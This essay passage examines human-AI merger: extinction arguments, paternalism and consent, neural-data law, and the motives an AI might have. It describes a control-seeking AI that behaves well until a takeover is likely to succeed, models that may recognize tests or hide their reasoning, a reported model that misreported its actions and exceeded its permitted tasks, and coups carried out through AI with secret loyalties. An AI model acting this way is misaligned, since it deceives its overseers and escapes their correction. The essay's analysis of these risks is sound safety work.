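Torres argues that Altman's merger would end humanity too, although Altman presents it as a way to survive. Truthdig makes the same charge more bluntly. Together, their argument is roughly this:

1. A superintelligence can't become a biological human, so people can join it only by becoming digital.
2. Digital people would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between them blurred. Torres regards them as a new species, "digital posthumans".
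3. If everyone either becomes digital or dies without descendants, no humans remain.
4. Such a merger is therefore human extinction.

Truthdig calls the belief that posthumans should replace humanity "pro-extinctionist" and applies the term to Altman.

Transhumanists can accept that *Homo sapiens* would disappear and deny that this would be a disaster. Biologists use the term pseudoextinction for a lineage that changes until they give it a new name, as distinct from one that dies out. People fear extinction mainly because it would kill everyone and leave no one to follow, but nobody would have died if every living person carried on in a new form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of the modern transhumanist movement, has written that our value lies in our ideals, experiences and the lives we live, not in our shape or the details of our biology.

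They can also question whether a digital person would have left humanity. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, proposes that the idea of a posthuman need not presuppose a human essence, because descendants of humans become posthuman when technical change makes them independent of the human world. By that standard, a woman who uploaded and no longer had a body might not be posthuman if she still worked, voted and talked with her sister.

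The transhumanist reply works only if people survive uploading. On the bodily view they don't, so if everyone uploaded, only copies of dead people would remain. The disagreement about extinction is therefore largely the long-standing one about whether a person could survive as an upload. The reply also doesn't address the people who would be left out. Torres asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds, and doubts that billionaires would let everyone join them.

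But the charge is too broad. The first step overlooks interfaces, which would let people keep their bodies and have children. Truthdig also says Altman predicted that people who decline to merge will be enslaved, but the remark it quotes was about a world in which no merge takes place. The article itself quotes him hoping that the future he wants "comes true for all of us". "Pro-extinctionist" is a better description of someone who welcomes humanity's replacement than of someone who believes, perhaps wrongly, that humanity would survive the change.

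### Four kinds of AI, one early offer

An advanced AI could also have reasons to propose a merger, and these would affect people at least as much as the reasons of the company that built it. The table lists four possibilities.

| The AI's motive | The merger it would offer | What it would do once it no longer needed her |
|---|---|---|
| It shares human aims | A partnership that she can change or end | Keep to the agreement and help her leave if she wanted to |
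| It is indifferent to people but finds them useful | An exchange of its abilities for her labor, knowledge or legal rights | Drop her, or use her resources for something else |
| It cares about people but overrides them | Protection and a better life, with its own judgment deciding what is better | Go on looking after her, whether or not she agreed |
| It seeks control | Whatever gains it access and trust | Take over the decisions and prevent her from leaving |

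AIs with different aims could behave the same way in the first month of a merger. A woman's AI might help with her work, remind her of things she would have forgotten, and switch off when she asks, so that she feels more capable and still in charge. An AI that shares her aims would do this because she wants it. An indifferent one would do it because she works better when she is satisfied. One that would override her would have had no reason to do so yet, because she has so far wanted what it thinks is good for her. One that seeks control would behave well because a complaint might lead people to shut it down.

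An AI that wants control could remain cooperative for a long time. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 to it, a successful takeover is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth nothing because people would shut it down. If an attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, it is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the AI cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the chance exceeds 10 percent. Its aims are the same above that threshold as below it, and people cannot use its good behavior below the threshold to predict what it will do above it.

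An indifferent AI would keep a woman in the merger only while her work was worth more to it than her upkeep. If her work is worth 12 and her upkeep costs 5, it keeps her. If better machines reduce the value of her work to 4, it doesn't. Until then, it would treat her as a well-meaning AI would, which game theorists call "pooling" because different types of player make the same move. To tell the types apart, she would have to ask for terms that an AI with bad motives would lose by accepting, such as regular inspection by outsiders and a way of leaving that she had tried and found to work. Even then, she would learn little from the AI's acceptance if it expected to be able to cancel the terms later.

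The later stages differ in what people lose. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three ways AI could disempower people. It could exercise power over them, weaken their ability to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. A control-seeking AI might do all three, while a caring one that overrode people might do the third while leaving them very comfortable. Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone can make humans lose control, even if no AI gains it. An AI with no stable aims fits none of the four rows, but a person who depended on it could still lose control of her own life.

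### What tests reveal about the motives of current systems

Developers can at least check what their systems do when instructions, limits and goals conflict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It also reports that in tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested but refused malicious requests least often, so its willingness to help should not be taken as concern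 for the people affected.

OpenAI's tests of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a worse result. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company called off an October release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the press reports don't name. But it was less prone to give up when a task became hard, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

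None of this shows that Astra wanted power. Training that rewards a model for finishing its task could make it more persistent and more careless about limits without giving it any aim of its own. But a person merged with such a system would have reason to worry either way, because she would depend on it to tell her what it had done on her behalf.

Tests like these can reveal bad behavior, show whether a new model is better or worse than the last, and give a company grounds to hold a model back. They can't prove that bad behavior won't occur. If a model passes 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000. A system that people used a million times a day could still fail almost 1,000 of those times. Even that estimate assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the model can't distinguish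 the two.

Tests may not reveal what an AI system wants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limits on the company's own assessment. Models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, they may have stronger hidden abilities, and their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, adds that researchers who read a model's written reasoning will miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. It also points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The critique stresses that these problems don't show the model to be unsafe.

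Outside testing has so far done little to settle the matter. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release (METR 2026). It studied how much the model might speed up AI research, and says its summary doesn't try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR's work is valuable for the question it studied, but it doesn't independently confirm what Anthropic reports about the model's behavior.

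If people ask a model what it wants, they can't assume the answer is accurate. The blogger thezvi warns in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that what models say about their inner states depends heavily on the circumstances of the conversation.

The most important case for a merger is how an AI system would treat people it no longer needed, and developers can only simulate that case. Current systems run on computers that people own and can switch off, so no one has observed it. Good behavior today is therefore consistent with all four rows of the table.

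### Protection through a shared identity

Hendrycks wants developers to give an AI a selfish reason to protect people by letting it build a shared history with them, an approach he calls "identity engineering". He thinks a system held back only by constraints has no reason to stay loyal when those constraints weaken. He compares the bond this would create between AI and people to parenthood. An infant can't control its parents, but they reorganize their lives around it because they regard its good as part of their own.

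His proposal would change how companies build assistants. A single system that treats hundreds of millions of users much the same would lose nothing of itself if it destroyed one of them, so he considers personalization a safety feature. He considers privacy one too, because a shared history is no longer unique once a company feeds it back into a model that serves everyone. He estimates, for illustration, that a close AI companion could carry 7 percent of a person's identity, compared with 9.3 percent for a spouse and 2 percent for a best friend. The AI's share drops to zero if it isn't sentient.

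Those percentages measure a person's reasons to care about the AI, but her safety depends on the AI's reasons to care about her. These could be far weaker under Hendrycks's own measure, which splits the credit for shared information among its carriers. Suppose a woman and an AI share 10 units of history that nobody else has, so each gets credit for 5. If her identity contains 100 units, the AI carries 5 percent of it. If the AI's identity contains 100,000 units, she carries only 0.005 percent of it. By this measure, the AI has a thousand times less reason to care about her than she has to care about it, and the gap widens as the AI's identity grows.

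The AI might not even lose those 10 units if she died. If it had a complete record of their history, it would still carry every piece, and her share of the credit would pass to it. Hendrycks's formula multiplies each share by how well its carrier is doing, so an AI that was doing better than she was would score slightly higher after her death, unless it also counted what they might have done together later.

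Hendrycks can reply that she would go on creating new history with the AI and might carry parts of its identity that it had not recorded. He also has two arguments that don't depend on the strength of one bond. AIs attached to different people would share an interest in resisting any attack on humanity. And an AI that discarded a weaker partner would look unreliable to other AIs, which might one day be outdated themselves. Both arguments would help if many such AIs existed and were powerful enough to matter. But many people have treated animals badly and their business partners well, and other AIs might similarly conclude that a system that abandons humans would still keep its word to its equals.

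A bond could also be fake. An AI with good records can easily remember a birthday or say how much it would miss someone, and a company that earns money from continued use has a reason to train it to do so. The woman would find it as hard to check whether its attachment was real as developers find it to check its other motives. The private history that was supposed to bind the AI to her would also make it much easier for the AI, or its maker, to persuade her. Even a real bond could end suddenly if the company replaced the AI's memory in an update, which Hendrycks counts as destroying the old AI rather than improving it.

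An AI would give better evidence of a bond if it gave up something it valued for her sake, for example by refusing its maker's order to deceive her. But an AI willing to defy its maker for one person would also be harder for anyone to correct if it was wrong about what was good for her.

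## Whether a benevolent merger would still need consent

If an AI cared about a woman and knew better than she did how a merger would turn out for her, letting her refuse might seem pointless, or even cruel. Parents, doctors and rulers have often reasoned this way, and sometimes they were right about what would happen.

Benevolence means promoting someone's good for their own sake. Suppose the woman's AI notices that she drinks too much. A harmless AI leaves her no worse off. An AI that is generous for gain helps her cut down because healthy customers renew their subscriptions. A benevolent AI helps her because drinking is bad for her. If it also locks the liquor cabinet after she has told it not to, its benevolence is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides her choice for her own good.

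Benevolence is a motive, so it doesn't guarantee a good result. A benevolent AI can make a terrible mistake, just as a greedy company can do people a lot of good.

### Four mergers

People can choose a merger or have it imposed on them, and either kind can benefit or harm them.

- **Chosen and beneficial:** A surgeon who is going blind chooses an interface through which an AI sees for her. She operates again and is delighted. Its maker could switch the service off at any time but never does.
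- **Chosen and harmful:** A composer joins his mind to an AI in the hope of writing better music. He knows that one in ten people who try this end up worse off, and he turns out to be one of them. He disconnects, but he remains anxious and can't finish a piece.
- **Imposed and beneficial:** A depressed man understands what an interface would do but refuses it, because he fears losing his personality. The AI that runs his clinic connects him in his sleep. His depression lifts, his personality survives, and he has thirty good years.
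- **Imposed and harmful:** An army connects its conscripts to a system that keeps them awake and obedient. They come home unable to sleep.

The conscripts' case is easy. The composer has reason to regret his choice, but he has no complaint against anyone who advised him honestly. It is hard to say how much the depressed man's complaint still matters, since he has had thirty good years and has little to regret.

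### Two novels about imposed benefits

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords station their ships above Earth's cities and end war and poverty. People live comfortably under them, though art and science decline. Generations later, the Overlords explain why they came. Human children have begun to change into something no longer human and will join the Overmind, a vast union of minds that the Overlords serve. The parents lose their children, and humanity dies out.

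The Overlords don't cause this change and see themselves as its midwives. They wrong humanity partly by hiding their purpose, because the people who welcomed them agreed to peace, not to the end of their species. They also can't claim that the parents' loss is for the parents' own good, since any gain goes to the Overmind and perhaps to the children. They may not even be acting for humanity's sake, because they take orders from the Overmind and part of their job is to stop humans from becoming a danger to other minds.

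In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994, Roger Williams imagines an AI that intends to benefit the people it affects. Its creator, Lawrence, has forbidden it to let a human come to harm by failing to act. When it gains power over matter, it makes everyone immortal, moves them into a simulated world and grants their every stated wish. Caroline, who was dying of cancer before the change, resents it.

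She has a good case even if we count the cure as a benefit. Prime Intellect could have cured her and stopped there, but it went on to remake everyone's existence without asking. In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says Lawrence's real failure was building a system that prevents him from fixing what is wrong.

Williams also doubts that its people are well off. He knew card counters who had mastered blackjack so thoroughly that they were bored even while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He concludes that people enjoy solving a problem because it changes them, so those who can no longer grow will be miserable. He may be wrong, since a clever enough AI might invent challenges that never run out. But his complaint about Lawrence's design would stand even if everyone were happy, because an AI can be mistaken about what is good for people,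 and nobody could correct this one.

### What counts as a benefit

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say happiness, some say getting what one wants, and some give a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy (running one's own life). Freedom from domination is a narrower standard, since it concerns only whether others have unchecked power over a person.

| Standard | Surgeon | Composer | Depressed man | Conscripts |
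|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Better off | Worse off | Better off | Worse off |
| Satisfied preferences | Better off | Worse off | Probably better off, despite one strong wish denied | Worse off |
| List of goods | Better off | Worse off | Gains friendship and work, loses some autonomy | Worse off |
| Freedom from domination | At the maker's mercy | No objection | At the AI's mercy | At the army's mercy |

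The three accounts of a good life differ only about the depressed man, and even he could have gained overall under all three. If happiness is what matters, his refusal counts only insofar as ignoring it distresses him. If satisfying preferences is what matters, his refusal is one preference among thousands. The objective-list account counts autonomy as a good in itself, but enough of the other goods could still outweigh it.

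So none of these accounts can rule out that a large enough benefit would justify ignoring a refusal. If consent matters even when the benefit is that large, part of the reason must be that the decision belonged to the man, not the clinic.

### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. If only happiness mattered, everyone should plug in. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Desire and objective-list accounts of well-being can both explain the refusal, since people may prefer a real life, and contact with reality may be one of the goods on the list.

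People may also refuse a merger partly because they prefer what they already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives were simulated, and many wanted to stay in the simulation. Someone who had already merged might be reluctant to leave for the same reason.

In Nozick's thought experiment, people choose whether to connect to the experience machine. Suppose instead that an AI connects a woman while she sleeps, though she has always said she would refuse, and she never finds out. She is no less happy than before. But she wanted real friends, and she doesn't have them, although she thinks she does.

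Late in the novel, Caroline and Lawrence find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal, and begin to value each day. Williams suggests that this may be another simulation, in which Prime Intellect is working out how to keep people happy in the long run. If so, it has made Caroline's life better by deceiving her about the thing she cared about most. A dying man who chose such a simulation to escape pain would have similar experiences without being deceived.

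### The kindly master

The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, draws on the Roman view that a slave with a kindly master is still a slave. Even if the master lets him do as he likes, he acts only with the master's permission. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. Interference includes removing one of her options, attaching a penalty to it or misleading her about it. Pettit compares a choice to a set of doors, and he argues that open doors aren't enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will.

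The surgeon in the first case agreed to the interface and it serves her well, but she can see only as long as the company that makes it allows her to. Her consent explains how she came to depend on the company, but it doesn't limit the company's power over her. She would be freer if a court could order the company to continue the service, even if the company never intended to stop it.

Being content doesn't make a person free. Pettit repeats an objection from Isaiah Berlin, that if freedom meant only getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. An AI that could adjust a woman's wishes could make her content in the same way, by removing her desire for the options closed to her.

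Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that people can lack freedom without knowing it. He is answering Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person. For Kolodny, subordination exists only between natural persons who are aware of the difference in power. By that standard, an AI that could secretly overrule a woman wouldn't subordinate her, although people who controlled the AI might if she knew of their power. Pettit's theory deals better with this case, though Kolodny's is about people and states.

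Pettit asks only for enough protection that people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he thinks social norms and the threat of being shunned can often restrain the powerful. Shunning might not deter an AI, so a person merged with one would need stronger checks on its power.

Many liberals define freedom as the absence of interference, so a master who never interferes seems to take none away. Boccacci (2023) argues in *Domination and Freedom* that these liberals can still object, because living under a master makes a slave's freedom less valuable even if it doesn't reduce the amount. On either view, someone could decide that the loss is worth accepting. Pettit accepts that freedom from domination isn't the only value, and a dying woman might reasonably prefer life under a kindly AI to no life at all.

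People who refused to merge could be just as exposed to a powerful AI. Pettit's argument therefore counts against unchecked power in general, and it counts against merging only when merging adds to that power.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to describe how a powerful AI could help people without simply obeying them. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his "decision" and uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where their wishes agreed.

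Yudkowsky names Prime Intellect's future as the kind he wanted to avoid, and he also wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own values. He writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf.

Yudkowsky's method would still let an AI overrule someone. If the depressed man would accept the interface as soon as a doctor showed him that it doesn't change personality, Yudkowsky would say that the man's volition is only a short distance from his decision. If he would accept it only after years of education, the distance is greater. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, the matter is settled when a person has heard the argument and still disagrees. But he thinks an AI needs different rules, because one that granted a deadly wish after its owner angrily told it to stop arguing would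 be little better than a murderer.

Under Yudkowsky's method, the AI would also need much more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to keep it out of one. By that rule, merging everyone would require far more agreement than preventing an irreversible merger. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Within days, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing the rules on agreement in advance, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace them with better ones.

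### Is hypothetical consent consent?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if a man would have sold you his car for $5,000, you can't leave the money on his doorstep and drive the car away. Correctly predicting that he would agree doesn't give you the right to the car that his actual agreement would have given you.

Predicting that someone would consent can justify acting when she can't be asked. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would die if they waited and would almost certainly agree. Once she wakes up and can decide, they have to ask her. If Caroline had been unconscious, Prime Intellect could have defended saving her life on the same grounds, but not everything it did afterwards, because by then it could have asked her.

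An AI that could predict the considered wishes of eight billion people could also ask them. Suppose it predicted that everyone would accept a merger and was right about 99 percent of them. If it went ahead without asking, it would merge 80 million people who would have refused.

The AI would also have to decide what counts as becoming wiser before it could predict what a wiser Fred would want. Fred might want different things after studying philosophy than after going to church, so the prediction would depend on which education the AI imagined for him. The more education it had to imagine, the more this choice would affect the prediction.

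The clinic's AI should therefore have used its knowledge to persuade the depressed man honestly. It could have shown him the evidence, introduced him to former patients and offered him a trial that he could end. If he still refused, it should have accepted his answer, even though he would have missed thirty good years. That is a real loss, and someone who cares only about happiness will think it too great. But a clinic that overrides refusals whenever it believes it is right will sometimes be wrong, and some patients will be worse off as a result.

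### When informed wishes conflict

Better information won't make everyone agree. Two sisters might know everything about a group mind, yet one might long for the closeness while the other dreaded it. Somebody would have to settle their disagreement only if the merger had to include everyone or would make separate life impossible. Otherwise, each sister could decide for herself.

Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60 percent. He gives no formula, but suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 each want a merger with a strength of 1, and the AI halves the weight of their preferences because they are inconsistent. Their total is 30. If ten others oppose the merger with a strength of 5 each, their total is 50 and the merger doesn't go ahead.

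This protects a minority with a lot to lose, but it requires a common scale for comparing different people's wishes, and nobody has one. It could also give fanatics too much influence, though Yudkowsky would discount wishes that didn't survive reflection. Where humanity's course is still open, he wants the AI to keep it open and wait for people to decide. If waiting means some people will die without a merger, that is a good reason to let them merge if they want to, but it doesn't justify merging everyone else.

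### Would a posthuman life be good for a human?

In the cases so far, it has been fairly clear what people gain, but a radical merger might offer goods that no human can imagine. In a 2005 paper defending posthuman dignity, Nick Bostrom argued that posthumans could have the same moral status as humans and might live more admirable lives. He pointed out that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. Elsewhere he has argued that something can be good for us even if we can't appreciate it now, provided we would value it once we could understand it.

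The philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees in *Humanity's End* (2010). He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for those of another. A human who became posthuman might have a life that was splendid for a posthuman, yet lose attachments and pursuits that had been good for her as a human.

Growing up poses a problem for Agar's argument. Adults lose most of what delighted them at four, yet hardly anyone thinks they should have stayed children. Agar can reply that growing up is part of a human life, but people differ greatly in what is good for them, so it is hard to see why their species should determine it. His argument is stronger if what is good for a person depends on what she cares about. A merger that replaced most of her cares might then benefit her successor more than her.

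If Agar is right, a benevolent AI could harm people by giving them a life that is good for a different kind of being. On Bostrom's view, people might turn down something wonderful because they couldn't understand it, but he also thinks individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements to use on themselves. His defense of posthuman lives therefore doesn't support imposing them.

Even people who expect AI to surpass humanity can object to force. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a more advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He thinks the most enthusiastic supporter of digital successors would still side with humanity. In his view, the aliens' art and science wouldn't cancel our rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to use force.

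### Catholic statements on remaking humanity

The Catholic Church objects even to some mergers that people would choose. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) offers guidelines for ensuring that AI upholds human dignity and the development of the whole person. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, calls the transhumanist quest for immortality through technology naive and arrogant. It describes posthumanism, which questions whether there is a human form worth preserving, as a kind of escapism, and it rejects "any form of substitution or suppression of the human".

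The Commission's reason is that dignity is a gift from God and doesn't come from a person's abilities. It regards dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and thinks disabled people's experience challenges the dream of escaping the body's limits. On this view, a person's consent can't justify every change to herself. Unbelievers have no reason to accept the premise about God, and even believers may find it hard to apply. For instance, the surgeon's interface restores a natural ability, but does so by joining her to a machine.

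The Commission's view of identity also gives it an argument against imposed mergers that an unbeliever can accept. It holds that identity is a task as well as a gift, and that nobody can do this task for someone else. It compares forming an identity to sewing a suit that fits instead of putting on a ready-made uniform. If part of what makes a life good is having shaped it oneself, an AI that made a woman wiser and happier overnight would have left out a part that only she could supply.

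## Who would set the terms

A person who willingly merged with a benevolent AI would still live under rules that someone else had written and might be able to change. Those rules would have to settle at least who may join, what it costs, how people leave, who may update the software, who may inspect it, who may use the data, who has to repair the system, and who may change its aims.

These powers depend on one another. Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and must also be able to reset goals. A user who may leave but can't inspect the system lacks a working loop, because she can't tell when she ought to leave. The power to change the system's aims matters most, since a system with new aims could make every other power hard to use.

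### Who holds these powers in 2026

| Term | Brain implant in a trial | Commercial AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The maker chooses participants, within limits the regulator approves | The provider, unless a state restricts it |
| Price | The maker usually pays; once a device is on sale, insurers or the state decide what they will cover | The provider |
| Updates | The maker, with the regulator's permission for major changes | The provider, often overnight |
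| Inspection | The regulator and the trial's ethics board | The provider, outsiders it invites, and some regulators |
| Data | The maker, within the consent form and privacy law | The provider, within its contract and privacy law |
| Repair | The maker | The provider |
| Exit | The user, though she needs a surgeon to remove the device | The user, unless an employer or school requires the service |
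| Aims | The maker, and the model provider if the implant works with an AI | The provider, which leaves some settings to the user |

The user's main power over the terms is to leave. Regulators can keep an unsafe implant off the market, but they generally can't make a company keep supporting a good one, as blind users of the Argus II implant discovered. People who use AI can recover some control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Nobody else can then change or withdraw their copy, though they need suitable hardware and have to fix any problems themselves.

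An implant that works with a commercial AI falls under both columns of the table. The man who used his Neuralink implant to give orders to Grok depended on two companies, both Elon Musk's. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which OpenAI's head co-founded. A small group could therefore end up with most of the powers in the table, and privacy law restricts only some of those powers.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

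In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment (Diario Oficial, 2021) requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people and to give special protection to brain activity and the information from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the amendment, brought the first well-known case under it. He had bought an Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. According to *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a summary from Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), he used the free license, so he couldn't export his own recordings, while the company kept them in its cloud. Emotiv answered that its users sign consent forms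 and that it anonymizes the data before any research. Girardi told Context, a news service, that he had never given permission for that use.

Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him on 9 August 2023. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the court held that storing and commercializing his brain data violated his physical and mental integrity and his right to privacy, and it ordered Emotiv to delete everything it held on him. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) quotes a further order meant to bring the headset's sale, use and data handling into line with the rules.

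The judgment shows that a court can enforce a broadly worded right against a foreign company. But deletion helps only users who want the company to hold less of their data. A user who wanted to move to a rival device would need a portable copy of her recordings. Stanford Law School also notes that the constitution doesn't establish which institution supervises information that companies derive from brain data, or what remedies apply. Without such an institution, each user has to discover the problem and go to court herself.

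### American laws on neural data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so states have acted on their own. Colorado and California passed the first laws on neural data in 2024, followed by Connecticut and Montana in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News. National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates* (2026) reports that Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed a bill on 2 September 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027.

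Vermont's law sets some of the clearest limits on how companies use neural data. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that a company needs the customer's consent to handle neural data and may use the data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected them for. The maker of a meditation headband couldn't use its customers' recordings for advertising insights merely because they had agreed to the recording. Selling the data requires separate consent. The law applies to any company that processes the neural data of 3,000 Vermont consumers, even one with no revenue.

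A company might try to avoid the limit by listing advertising among its purposes from the start, and Cooley doesn't say whether that would work. It is also unclear whether a company may use the recordings to train its own AI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it, and it doesn't take effect until 2028. The law exempts health information that federal medical privacy rules already cover, so it may not apply to many patients with implants.

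The states also define neural data differently. Vermont includes only measurements of the brain and spinal cord, which excludes nerve signals that a wristband reads in the arm. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* reports that Colorado includes those signals, but covers neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify people. Brain recordings used only to guess customers' moods might therefore not be covered in Colorado.

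California has gone further for employees. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, with an exception for safety. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $500 per violation. The law would not stop an employer from preferring to hire people who had merged with AI.

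The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them about neural data. But according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, it has to proceed case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility. In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill raises concerns about companies that combine neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms. If Congress passed it, the FTC would only have to study how to govern neural data.

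All these measures mainly cover data and leave repairs, updates and the system's aims largely to contracts. Vermont came close to addressing the system's aims in a separate bill, which would have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent. Legislators removed its enforceable provisions before passing it and asked an advisory council to report by January 2027.

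### International standards and manipulation

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. It covers more of the terms than most national laws do, including care for research participants after a study, but it isn't binding.

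Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain interfaces as one way of applying such techniques. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

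The rule would cover an implant that secretly made its owner buy things she couldn't afford. It would be much harder to apply to an assistant that encouraged its user to hand over one more decision every month, because each step might be harmless and the user might have taken it anyway. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect a soldier whose army required her to merge with AI.

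### Do neurorights add anything?

The Neurorights Foundation campaigns for five new rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement, and protection from bias. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that legislators should not adopt them. He thinks that the proposed rights are poorly defined, that adding rights weakens existing ones, and that supporters treat the brain as more special than it is. International law already protects freedom of thought, and privacy law already protects personal information.

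Chilean lawyers had similar doubts about their country's reform. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021), in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*, criticized the amendment in the year Chile adopted it. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri revisited these doubts after the Emotiv judgment. The judgment partly supports the critics, since the Court relied on ordinary privacy as well as mental integrity, so Girardi might have won without the amendment.

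The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* asks whether mental privacy is separate from other kinds of privacy. A year of conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more about a person's fears than a headband that measures how relaxed they are. California's law for employees excludes neural information that employers infer from other sources. Delaware's law covers inferences from ordinary data when companies use them to reveal a sensitive characteristic. This seems better, because the harm doesn't depend on where the information came from.

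Supporters of neurorights can answer that people can choose what they type but not which signals their brains give off. This is a good reason for strict rules on recording those signals, but it doesn't show that the rules have to be new human rights. A right to mental privacy also wouldn't require a company to keep an implant working. Someone who merged with an AI might gain more from ordinary rules on repair and continuity of service, like those that stop a water company from cutting off a hospital.

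### How a small group could take control

Laws restrain the powerful only while people are willing and able to enforce them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, officials and experts, who could all refuse to help. In August 1991, the coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems doing the same work would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

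Replacing people also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has an independent 1 in 200 chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.7 percent chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance is 95 percent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

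They are writing about AI systems, but a merger would extend the danger to citizens themselves. Whoever controlled the updates wouldn't need to replace a reluctant soldier if they could change what she noticed or whom she trusted. Today's implants can't do this, but an AI assistant that selected her news and drafted her reports could already do some of it.

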